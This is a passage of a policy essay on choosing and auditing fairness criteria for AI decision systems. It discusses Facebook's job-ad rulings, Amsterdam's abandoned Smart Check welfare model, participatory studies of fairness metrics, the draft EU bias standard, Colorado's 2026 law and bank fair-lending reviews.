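Whether this clears the employer depends on why women applied for office jobs. If they freely preferred office work, comparing applicants within each type of job seems right. If recruiters steered them away from technical jobs, the same comparison hides the discrimination. The metric can be the same in both cases, so someone has to argue for each condition used in the comparison, and a court has to accept or reject the argument. An employer free to choose the conditions can usually find some that shrink a gap. Adding conditions also eventually makes the groups too small to compare reliably.

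Summarising the results creates another difficulty. Amazon's fairness software, SageMaker Clarify, reports a single average, in which each subgroup counts in proportion to its size:

CDD = (n₁ × DD₁ + n₂ × DD₂ + …) ÷ n

Here DD is the disparity within the subgroup identified by its subscript, and n is the number of people. Suppose the employer had invited 255 men and 45 women for the technical jobs. Women would then be 27.5% of those rejected for these jobs and 15% of those invited, a disparity of 12.5 points. If the office jobs had no disparity, the average would be 6.25 points, half the disparity in the technical jobs. Disparities in opposite directions could cancel out entirely. A judge therefore needs the result for each subgroup as well as the average.

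### Facebook's job advertisements

Two decisions about Facebook show how public bodies can use figures to reach a finding without any fixed threshold. The campaign group Global Witness bought job advertisements on Facebook without targeting men or women. Facebook's system chose who saw them, and it showed jobs mostly to the sex that stereotypically holds them. Global Witness and women's rights organisations complained to the Dutch and French equality bodies, which handle discrimination complaints.

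In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, which owns Facebook, had unlawfully discriminated by sex. In October 2025 France's Defender of Rights also decided against Meta and called the practice indirect discrimination. Under the European tests, a skewed audience can lead to such a result. The practice looks neutral, since the system tries to show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond, but it disadvantages many women who never learn of certain jobs and many men who never learn of others. Because the advertiser had not asked for a skewed audience, the figures suggest that Facebook's system caused it and support a presumption of discrimination. Meta must then disprove that presumption or justify the practice. Showing people relevant advertisements is a legitimate aim, but Meta would also have to show that the aim requires such an uneven audience.

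Meta disagreed with the French decision. In its defence, it has said publicly that it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender in these countries. But the complaints concerned what Facebook's system did after advertisers had made their choices. A stronger defence would be that women and men respond to different advertisements and the system only follows their interests. In the terms of Wachter and colleagues, Meta could ask for a comparison among people with the same predicted interest in a job, and the gap might largely disappear. But Facebook predicts interest partly from past behaviour, including how people responded to the advertisements it chose to show them. Someone who has rarely seen an advertisement for a mechanic's job has had little chance to click on one. An equality body can reasonably refuse to let Meta explain the gap by a prediction that the gap helped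 to produce. Neither decision binds Meta as a court judgment would, so a court may yet have to rule on that argument.

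## Who should choose the criteria, and how?

The Dutch and French equality bodies could wait for a complaint before deciding how to compare Facebook's audiences, but an auditor needs a criterion before testing starts. Discrimination law usually allows more than one criterion. Somebody has to decide whether to use an AI system for the task at all, which groups to compare, which mistakes matter most and how large a gap to tolerate. The people best placed to make one of these decisions may be badly placed to make another.

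### Lawmakers, companies, auditors and the people affected

A legislature answers to voters and can hold every company to the same public test, which makes results comparable and stops companies from choosing an easier one. A regulator can do the same, usually with more technical knowledge but a weaker democratic mandate. But a single rule then has to cover very different uses. Officials may also set numerical thresholds with less thought than people assume, as the origins of the four-fifths rule suggest.

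The organization that builds or uses a system knows more than outsiders do about its purpose, its data and the consequences of its mistakes. A draft European standard would let providers choose the criteria, and makers of testing software often leave the choice to their customers. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, tells customers to consult "appropriate stakeholders" about which measure suits their application. But an organization with a free choice can pick a test it knows it will pass, or not test. The city of Rotterdam admitted that it had never run code to check whether its welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

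Auditors see many systems and know which metrics the data can support. But nobody elected them, and the company being audited often pays them. If auditors each pick their own criterion, two of them could also examine the same system and reach opposite verdicts. It would be safer for auditors to report results on several metrics and leave the choice of criterion to someone else.

The people affected by an AI system suffer from its mistakes and may know of harms that no data set records. They also have the least say when others choose the criteria. There are doubts about whether they would choose well and whether a small panel can represent everyone, and researchers have begun to collect evidence on both questions.

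### A tree of questions

Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) noted in *Aequitas*, which introduced their audit toolkit, that there is no consensus on which metric to use. To help users choose, the toolkit's developers drew a "fairness tree", a chart of questions in which each path ends at a metric. The AI Verify Foundation in Singapore has adapted the tree for its testing software.

The first question in the tree is whether the user cares more about whom the system selects or about its mistakes. A user who cares about selection chooses between equal numbers from each group and equal selection rates (demographic parity). A user who cares about mistakes must say whether the decision is punitive, meaning selection can hurt a person, or assistive, meaning selection helps. The user then compares false positives between groups if the decision is punitive, or false negatives if it is assistive.

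The user then chooses the denominator for the error rate. In a punitive system, the number of people wrongly selected can be divided by the number of people in the group, the number of them selected, or the number of them who should not have been selected. For an assistive system that can help only a few of the people in need, the tree leads the user to compare true positive rates, the share of people in need who get help. Suppose a programme reaches 12% of the people in need in one group and 6% in another. The shares it misses, 88% and 94%, look almost equal, even though people in need in the first group are twice as likely to get help.

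The tree leads to different answers for a welfare-fraud detector and a hiring tool. Oracle's *Fairness Metrics*, a guide to the software company's toolkit, uses choosing which applicants to interview as its example of an assistive decision.

| | Welfare-fraud detector | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| What selection leads to | An investigation (punitive) | An interview (assistive) |
| The mistake that hurts people more | Investigating someone who did nothing wrong | Rejecting someone who could do the job |
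| Metric | False positives as a share of the group, of those flagged, or of those who did nothing wrong | True positive rate (equal opportunity) |
| Outcomes the auditor must know | For the first two versions, only those of people flagged | Those of qualified people, including the ones rejected |

The last row matters in practice because an organization's records limit which metrics it can compute. A welfare office learns whether it was right about the people it investigated, so it can compute two of its three possible metrics from its own records. An employer rarely has such records for the people it rejected, so it may have to use selection rates even if it cares more about mistakes.

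The answers also depend on who gives them. *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that predicts which families are at risk of problems such as child neglect, so that social services can step in early. An official might call the tool assistive and worry about spending money on families who do not need help. A parent who fears losing a child might call it punitive and worry about being flagged by mistake. The tree would lead them to different metrics, and it offers no way to settle who is right.

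*AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), an Alan Turing Institute workbook for British civil servants, treats the choice of criteria as a matter for discussion. One exercise concerns software that helps family doctors diagnose skin conditions. The software performs equally well across ethnic groups but misses more high-risk cases in patients with darker skin, including among Black patients. The developers decide to compare patients by skin tone instead of ethnicity, and participants then discuss which metric to use. No metric could have fixed the original test, because it compared the wrong groups.

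The project team then writes a "Fairness Position Statement", which names the chosen metrics and explains the reasons in plain language. For the fraud detector, the team might write that the office compares wrongful investigations because they cause distress and delay payments. For the hiring tool, it might write that the employer compares how often qualified people get an interview because a missed interview can cost them a job. The statement makes it harder for a company to switch metrics after seeing the results. But the team publishes it once the decision is final, so the people affected can review the choice but don't make it. The workbook tells teams to work with affected communities earlier, to check that the project's aims are acceptable to them. The fairness tree doesn't include this check because it assumes that someone has already decided to use the system.

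### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam followed most of this advice, and its project still failed. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) tells staff to work out which groups a system might harm and how, and then to choose a metric with a fairness tree. Since 2019, the city had been designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications deserved investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those cases and save €2.4 million a year.

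Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave them the code and ran their tests on its own records, because privacy law prevented it from handing over data about individuals. Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and excluded gender, nationality and age. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations.

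The city chose to equalise the "false positive share", the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group, so that each group would carry the same burden of needless investigations. This is one of the measures the fairness tree gives for punitive systems. The city rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, because it thought this measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. The original model gave these results.

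| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share (of the whole group) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate (of those not worth investigating) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate (of those flagged) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks unfair to non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and unfair to Dutch applicants on the last. The city's chosen measure makes the disparity look smaller than the false positive rate does. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data deserved investigation. At those rates, a model with equal false positive shares would still be 1.3 times as likely to flag a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong as a Dutch one. The difference would shrink if few applicants in either group deserved investigation. That is probably closer to the truth, since the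 city's caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

The original model's false positive share was nearly twice as high for people with non-Western nationalities as for people with Western ones. To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among cases that had not deserved investigation, it did the reverse. This weakened the link that the model could learn between nationality and suspicion, and the gap almost disappeared.

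But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap between parents and people without children, two groups the city had not compared. The impossibility results show that a model cannot satisfy all the criteria at once when base rates differ, but not that every improvement on one criterion makes another worse. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

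In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than non-Dutch people, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding those who should be investigated. The extra investigations probably came from a cut-off that was too low, because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation. Nobody has explained why the bias changed direction.

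Chance may be part of the explanation. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged one applicant in ten, a 22% gap between the sexes would arise by chance about 19% of the time. If it wrongly flagged three in ten, that probability would fall to about 1%. A city planning a pilot to test for bias needs to work out beforehand how many applications the test will require.

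### What the Participation Council objected to

Amsterdam also consulted the people affected, through its Participation Council, whose 15 members include benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, and its comments persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to leave out age. The council still opposed the project, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. It said that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent (Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes MIT Technology Review's account).

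The council sent this letter two months before the city tested the first model for bias. Its members objected to the use of the system, while the city was asking how to make it fair, so no test result could have answered their objection. The council could only advise, and the city went ahead with approval from its own privacy advisers and the consultancy Deloitte. Amsterdam's elected city council heard about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member of the city council, said that questions such as "What is bias?" belong to politics and ethics and do not fit into a checkbox.

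Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the Participation Council would ever have agreed, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system. But their fears were reasonable, because the national childcare benefits scandal had brought down the Dutch government in 2021, and they turned out to be right that the model might discriminate.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, records that Smart Check is out of use. The entry still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process "on almost all sensitive characteristics",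 and it leaves out the pilot's results.

Scrapping Smart Check returned the work to caseworkers, who were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, finds the decision hard to accept because the old process has biases too. An audit criterion that applies only to the algorithm cannot show whether scrapping it makes the process fairer. The city should have compared the algorithm with caseworkers on the same applications, but accounts disagree about whether it did. Pulitzer Center describes caseworkers reviewing the same applications during the pilot, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers, which made a comparison impossible.

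A fair comparison would also count things that error rates don't measure. Henk Kroon, who helps people claim benefits, fears that an algorithm lets officials "hide themselves behind digital walls", so that its mistakes are harder to challenge than a caseworker's. If he is right, an algorithm could make slightly fewer mistakes than caseworkers and still leave claimants worse off.

### What people choose when researchers ask

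The Participation Council rejected the system, but researchers have mostly asked people the narrower question of what would make a system fair if someone used it. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), Srivastava, Heidari and Krause showed people pairs of algorithms and asked which one discriminated more. Each answer determined the next pair, so a few questions could find the metric that best matched a person's judgments. Demographic parity was usually the best match, both for predicting crime and for predicting skin cancer, even after the researchers explained the alternatives. But this kind of experiment can only match people to metrics that experts have already defined.

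Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, let 18 people with no training in AI write their own criteria for judging a simple model that rated German borrowers as good or bad credit risks. In sessions of about 95 minutes, participants first said in their own words what fairness meant to them. The researchers then explained eight standard metrics as examples, and participants used a computer tool to turn their ideas into criteria and test the model against them.

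They produced 47 criteria.

| Type of criterion | Criteria | Participants who wrote one |
|---|---|---|
| An existing metric | 15 | 8 |
| Several existing metrics combined | 8 | 6 |
| A new metric about outcomes | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about how the model decides | 18 | 12 |

The largest group of criteria was procedural. Ten of these 18 rules barred the model from using certain information, such as a borrower's gender, status as a foreign worker or telephone. Others ranked the information by how much influence it should have. One participant wanted gender and age to have none, savings to have some, and credit history to have the most. Group metrics cannot test such rules because they measure only results. An auditor would have to inspect the model, which is easy for a simple model like this one but much harder for a complex one.

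Participants also wanted to protect people whom discrimination law does not cover. Of the 15 criteria that used an existing metric, only two compared groups by age or gender. One participant applied equal opportunity to unskilled workers, so that those with good credit would have the same chance of a good rating as people in other jobs. Another wanted to protect borrowers under 25 and over 65, while researchers who use these data usually protect only the young. All the participants who combined metrics required the model to pass every one. One of them wanted women and men to receive good ratings at the same rate, and each person's rating to stay the same if only their gender changed.

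Some of the criteria counted as new already existed. Three of the six new metrics were the false negative rate, which experts already use but the researchers had not shown to participants. A ban on using gender is also an old idea, and its known weakness is that other information can stand in for gender. A model could satisfy many of the procedural rules and still give women lower scores. The rules can still be worthwhile, because someone may reasonably object to a bank using their telephone against them even if it makes no difference to any group's average.

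Jackson and colleagues asked a larger group to act as auditors. They recruited 110 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and wrote 13 scenarios based on real government uses of AI. Each person judged up to three scenarios, rating how risky a mistake would be, naming the groups it might harm and saying whom the designers should protect first. Participants rated the detection of immigration fraud at 4.3 out of 5 for risk and the management of renewable energy at 3.2. Their ratings rose with the researchers' own estimates of harm, but only by 0.14 points for each step on a five-point scale.

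In 81.5% of responses, participants named at least one group that the researchers considered at risk, but on average they named only about half of those groups. They usually noticed risks to racial minorities. They named women or men in half of the cases where the researchers thought gender mattered, and parents in only 29% of such cases. Amsterdam overlooked parents too, and journalists found that bias only because they tested for it. Ordinary people can add groups to an auditor's list, but they cannot replace a systematic check. The researchers' list of at-risk groups was the opinion of four people, so participants may have disagreed about some of the groups they left out rather than overlooked them.

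In the survey, about 87% of participants agreed that algorithms should sometimes consider people's backgrounds to make fairer decisions, and 74% rejected the idea that AI should rely only on objective data. The study's training material may have encouraged these answers, because it showed participants, before they began, how a fictional social worker named Eric, who helps people with housing and employment, would audit a system.

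### Can a panel be trusted with the choice?

One objection to participation is that panels are rarely representative. Amsterdam's panel had 15 members, Luo and colleagues recruited their 18 participants through a university's notices and social media, and Prolific attracts people who are comfortable online. Jackson and colleagues found no link between participants' demographic characteristics and their ratings of risk, and suggest that organisers focus less on demographic representation and more on good discussion. Their sample is too small to support that advice, because it included only 14 people with disabilities and five immigrants or refugees.

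A panel's task determines how representative it needs to be. A few claimants can usefully explain how an investigation affects a family, even if other claimants would describe it differently. The officials and consultants who approved Smart Check were not a representative sample of Amsterdam either. But representation matters a great deal when a panel decides whose disadvantage to correct. When Amsterdam corrected its model for nationality, the gap for parents grew, and a panel without parents could easily have made the same choice.

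Another objection is that people's preferences are too unstable to serve as a standard. In Jackson and colleagues' survey, 90% of participants agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, and 49.5% agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and not consider those things, so at least 39% must have agreed with both. This is a good reason not to base an audit criterion on an opinion poll about principles. It is a weaker objection to the method of Luo and colleagues, whose participants worked with a particular model and often revised their ideas as they learned what those ideas meant in practice. Changing one's mind for that reason is part of choosing well, and an organisation can let a panel do so and then fix the criterion before the audit begins.

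The most serious worry is that a majority may choose a criterion that suits itself. People who will never claim benefits might accept an intrusive fraud detector. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that benefit recipients in surveys fundamentally rejected AI in welfare decisions, and that a right of appeal hardly changed their view. A panel drawn from the general public could therefore approve a system that most of the people subject to it oppose.

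A panel made up only of claimants would have the same problem. In Amsterdam's data, Dutch applicants could have complained about the false discovery rate and non-Dutch applicants about the false positive rate. If each group had voted for the metric that supported its complaint, the larger group would have won. Many people do think about others when they choose. In Luo and colleagues' study, 13 of the 18 participants considered biases that other people might face, though none of them had a loan at stake.

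An organisation can reduce the risk of a majority overriding smaller groups by requiring support from each affected group, but then any one group can block every proposal. Discrimination law also protects smaller groups by limiting what a majority may choose, but it limits their choices too. For example, an American employer could not use separate cut-offs for women and men in a hiring test even if every applicant on the panel wanted them.

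## What do laws and technical standards tell auditors to check?

Few laws or technical standards specify which fairness criterion companies and panels must use. Most rules written for AI systems require an organisation to look for bias and record what it finds, but let it decide how to measure the bias and how much to accept. An auditor working under any of these rules has to know which groups to compare, which metric to compute, what result counts as a failure, and who checks the work.

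| | Groups | Metric | Threshold | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the draft standard on bias | Start from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter | Provider chooses and justifies | Provider fixes before testing | Usually the provider itself |
| Colorado's 2024 law (repealed) | Groups protected by discrimination law | None named | "Reasonable care" | Deployer assesses itself, attorney general enforces |
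| Colorado's 2026 law | None named | None named | None named | Attorney general, for notices and records |
| US fair-lending supervision | Many in law, mostly race and sex in practice | Lender chooses | Lender chooses | Lender's own team, then government examiners |

New York City's law on hiring tools is unusual in prescribing a metric, the impact ratio, but even that law sets no passing mark.

### What the EU AI Act requires

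The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a school place or a welfare benefit. Article 10, its main provision on bias, requires providers to manage their training, validation and testing data in ways that suit the system's purpose. Providers must also look for possible sources of bias and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce certain kinds (Davis and Schmidt, 2025, *Standardised bias?*). For example, the provider of a hiring tool might have to check whether its records include enough older women, or whether past managers rated women unfairly.

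Article 10 does not specify a fairness metric or an acceptable gap between groups. It also concerns data, whereas group metrics such as demographic parity and equal opportunity describe decisions. A tool trained on representative records can still make more mistakes about one group than another. *It's complicated* (2025) points out that if the Act requires tests only of a system's input data, technical standards cannot necessarily require tests of its output, though they may sometimes do so.

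Most providers of these systems will check their own compliance. Napolitano (2026) notes in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* that the Act does not require an external audit before most of them go into use, and that a provider can even declare that its system is not high-risk. An amendment in force since July 2026 also postponed the duties for systems such as hiring tools to 2 December 2027 (*National Law Review*, July 2026).

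Technical standards are meant to supply the missing detail. *Standard Setting*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes a six-step process. The European Commission requests a standard, and two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, draft it. They then open the draft for comment, hold a formal vote and publish the result. The Commission then assesses the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Once it is cited, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Following the standard is optional, but a company that doesn't has to demonstrate compliance some other way, so most will probably follow it. The first citation, for a standard on quality management, came on 14 October 2026.

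### The draft European standard on bias

The most important standard for fairness, prEN 18283, is still a draft. Work on it began in November 2024, and it opened for public comment in October 2026. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that a companion draft on data set quality, prEN 18284, incorporates prEN 18283 by reference.

According to Napolitano, the draft requires a provider to first identify the groups at risk, starting from Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. That article forbids discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, colour, ethnic or social origin, genetic features, language, religion or belief, political or other opinion, membership of a national minority, property, birth, disability, age or sexual orientation. The article lists more grounds than the EU's discrimination directives, and the words "such as" allow for others. Being a parent is not listed,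 so a city that checked only the listed grounds could repeat Amsterdam's oversight.

The provider must then choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice. The draft says that a system cannot do best on every metric at once. The tool described earlier selected 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both group A and group B. Its provider could choose equal opportunity, explain that a qualified person denied an interview may miss out on a job, and report no gap. If it chose demographic parity instead, it would have to report selection rates of 50% and 32%. The draft seems to allow either choice if the provider can defend it.

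The provider must also set its tolerances before testing. This stops it from finding a gap of six percentage points and then deciding that seven is acceptable, but it can still choose seven at the start. The rule will be hard to enforce because a provider has usually seen many informal results before the official test.

The draft's strictest feature is that the provider has to show that the system is acceptable. Under an ordinary significance test, the system counts as acceptable until the evidence suggests otherwise. This difference can change the result. Suppose a tool invites 38% of 500 men and 34% of 500 women, and the provider has set a tolerance of five points. The tool passes an ordinary test, because chance alone would produce a gap of four points or more about 19% of the time. But at the usual 95% confidence level, the true gap could be as large as nine points, so a provider that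 has to prove the gap is below five would fail. If the observed rates stayed the same, it would need about 12,500 applicants of each sex to pass.

Small groups make such proof even harder. Suppose 50 disabled people apply alongside many thousands of others, and the tool invites 36% of each group. The provider could show only that the selection rate for disabled applicants is no more than about 11 percentage points lower. It might then collect more data, which would be good, or set a looser tolerance for small groups, which would leave those groups with the least protection.

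All these choices go into a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation. Regulators can see that documentation, but people affected by the system's decisions cannot. European law gives them some rights to an explanation of an automated decision, but no right to know in advance which fairness objective the provider chose or how much bias it accepted. A rejected job applicant sees only one decision and has no figures showing how the system treats different groups. Napolitano points out that the discrimination in Facebook's job advertisements became known only because Global Witness investigated it. In France, the group found that women made up 93% of the audience for advertisements for preschool teaching jobs and 6% of the audience for those for mechanics' jobs.

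The draft requires providers to test the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. In the earlier hiring example, the impact ratio was 0.89 for the tool's invitations and 0.70 for the employer's hires, so a provider could calculate the first ratio without ever learning the second. This limit is partly practical, since the provider sells the tool and the employer does the hiring. Somebody still has to measure the real-world outcomes, but under this draft it's possible that nobody will.

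DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the German standards body's catalogue entry for the draft, says the draft's official scope includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The test therefore depends partly on what the companies intended. But a job applicant may object to a bias that suits both the seller of a tool and the employer using it, such as a preference for people who have never taken a career break.

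### Should standards bodies settle questions of rights?

Davis and Schmidt argue that the AI Act in effect hands difficult moral questions to standards bodies, whose expertise is mainly technical. These bodies arguably lack the authority to answer such questions themselves, but if they wait for everyone with a stake to agree, they may wait forever. They also risk writing a standard too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the variety of systems it covers. Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, have both taken part in the standard-setting process. They accept in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* that the process works well for making products compatible and physically safe, but they think it has too little public scrutiny and accountability for questions of fundamental rights.

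In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominate JTC 21, the committee writing the AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and release the committee's minutes.

The European Commission replied that standards affect the law only once it has assessed and cited them, and that national governments and the European Parliament can object even then. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, and anyone may comment on a draft during the public enquiry. The Commission cited a survey by the committee in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It also defended a central role for industry, saying that companies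 have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards.

Some of this is persuasive. The participants include Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, and the European Trade Union Confederation, which proposed extra guidance on reducing bias when an earlier draft circulated in March 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. The survey is weaker evidence. The Commission says it cannot see the experts' professional affiliations, only which national body appointed each of them. The "independents" could also include consultants with clients in the industry, which is why the campaigners wanted the clients' names.

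The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November and found no maladministration by the Commission. Two days later, though, the Ombudsman's office announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that it had asked the Commission for more transparency about how the standards bodies work.

This arrangement would be hard to replace. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that standards which translate fundamental rights into technical terms could be the way forward. It also cites a proposal by the legal scholar Martin Ebers that binding law should say which biases are prohibited and how companies should reduce them. Ebers's proposal would leave the decision to elected legislators, but they would have to write rules for recruitment, credit and welfare that still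 make sense several years later. The history of the four-fifths rule suggests that this would be difficult.

Who sits on the committee may also matter less than either side assumes, because the draft leaves the central decision, which fairness metric to use, to the provider. That could cause trouble when the Commission reviews the draft. Under the Commission's checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. A provider's justified choice of metric may not be arbitrary, but two providers with identical tools could still reach opposite verdicts by choosing different metrics.

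### International and national standards

In 2021 ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published the technical report TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making*. It gives auditors a vocabulary and a set of methods, but as a technical report it sets no requirements for companies to meet, so it does not settle what auditors should check. Smith (2023), in *Operationalising AI bias standards*, counts 23 types of bias covered by the report. Some are faults in data, while others are human habits, such as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

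A later specification, TS 12791, covers how to treat unwanted bias in systems that sort people into categories or predict a number. It follows a system's life cycle, starting with planning. The published contents list (ISO/IEC, 2024) shows that at this stage an organisation identifies stakeholders and their needs, considers data sources and sets acceptance criteria. The document defines an "at-risk group" as the people whom unwanted bias could harm, which is broader than a list of protected characteristics and relies more on the organisation's judgment. Davis and Schmidt observe that TS 12791 does not address the dispute about what bias is and how to correct it. An auditor can use the specification to check whether a company set an acceptance criterion, but would need another source to judge whether the criterion was good.

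The engineers' association IEEE uses the term "bias profile" in its standard IEEE 7003-2024 for a record that developers keep throughout a system's life. The record covers whom the system might affect, how well the data represent them, and how the developers dealt with the risks of bias they found. An auditor can use it to see when and why developers made a decision, which is difficult to reconstruct once a product is on sale.

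India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), a government body, published a voluntary standard in 2023 that is closer to a conventional product test. An evaluator assesses the risk of bias, sets thresholds for the chosen metrics, tests the system against them and gives it a fairness rating. Buyers can easily understand a rating, but they can compare two ratings only if the evaluators used the same metrics, groups and thresholds.

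### Colorado's reversal

American states have tried to regulate AI decisions, and Colorado has now done so in two quite different ways. Its 2024 AI Act, the first broad state law on the subject, applied to systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and medical care. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme, carry out impact assessments, tell people about the decisions and let them challenge the results. A company that discovered discrimination had to report it to the state attorney general.

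That law set no metric or threshold, but an auditor could have checked whether a company's impact assessment considered discrimination. The auditor could also have checked for reasonable care, which a company could show by following the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency.

On 14 May 2026, before these duties took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the Act. Most of the new law applies from 1 January 2027. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, compares the two laws.

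| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Notice that a system is in use | Yes | Yes, with less detail |
| How much the system must affect the decision | "Substantial factor" | Anything more than a minimal factor |
| Banks and credit unions | Exemptions | No exemption |

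People will get a notice after a decision that goes against them, describing the system's part in it and how to find out more. They can correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, ask for a human to reconsider. These rights help someone whose file contains a mistake, but they do little for a woman rejected by a tool that gives women lower scores, because her file may be accurate and she can't see anyone else's to compare.

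The sponsor of both laws, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, called the first "pretty aggressive" and said that perhaps he had been a little ahead of his time. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), Polis spoke of using as little regulation as possible to achieve the best outcome, though he was talking about the state's rules in general. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law, arguing that it violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and the US Justice Department asked to join the case. The equal protection claim resembles the Office of Legal Counsel's later argument that pressure to avoid disparities pushes companies to treat people differently by race.

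Critics think the new law dropped the parts that mattered. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, lists the lost duties in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) and objects that people cannot sue companies under the law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation first. EPIC also says that many likely users of these systems are exempt, while Goodwin emphasises that the new law removed many exemptions. Both can be right, because the legislature dropped the exemptions for banks but kept some for healthcare organisations.

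Goodwin thinks companies may end up testing anyway. If a decision breaks existing discrimination law, the new Act divides liability between the developer and the deployer according to fault, and voids contracts that would shift the cost between them. A developer that could once have made its customers pay now has a reason to find out whether its tool discriminates. This is plausible, but it depends on rejected applicants suspecting discrimination and bringing claims with less information than the 2024 law would have produced.

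California and Illinois tie AI more directly to their existing discrimination law. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, apply its ban on discrimination to automated decision systems. Under these regulations, a company's bias testing, or lack of it, is relevant evidence when someone brings a claim. Employers must also keep their records for four years. This gives companies a reason to test well, because a court may consider how good and how recent the testing was, and what the company did about the results. Separate privacy regulations in California cover notice, opting out and risk assessments.

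Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that result in discrimination, and specifically to use postcodes as a proxy for protected characteristics. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for employment decisions. Ordinary people in the study by Luo and colleagues often wrote similar rules about inputs. An auditor can check for postcodes by reading the list of variables, although another variable, such as the distance from home to work, may contain the same information. Neither state tells employers which metric to use or what gap is too large.

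### Half a century of fair-lending programmes

American banks have worked under a similarly vague duty for about 50 years. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbid discrimination in lending, and lenders have used statistical scoring for most of that time. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists to learn how banks comply.

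Fair lending law differs most from employment law in who starts an investigation. The EEOC mostly waits for a worker to complain, while bank regulators can routinely send examiners to a lender, whether or not anyone suspects discrimination, and tell it to correct weaknesses in its programme. Everyone interviewed from a covered lender described a team responsible for fair lending, and almost all said they were expected to test their models.

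In a typical review, staff first rate the model's risk. A model that decides who gets a loan receives more attention than one far removed from customers. Staff then check whether each variable has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness and whether it correlates closely with a protected characteristic. Some lenders keep green, yellow and red lists of variables and ban those on the red list.

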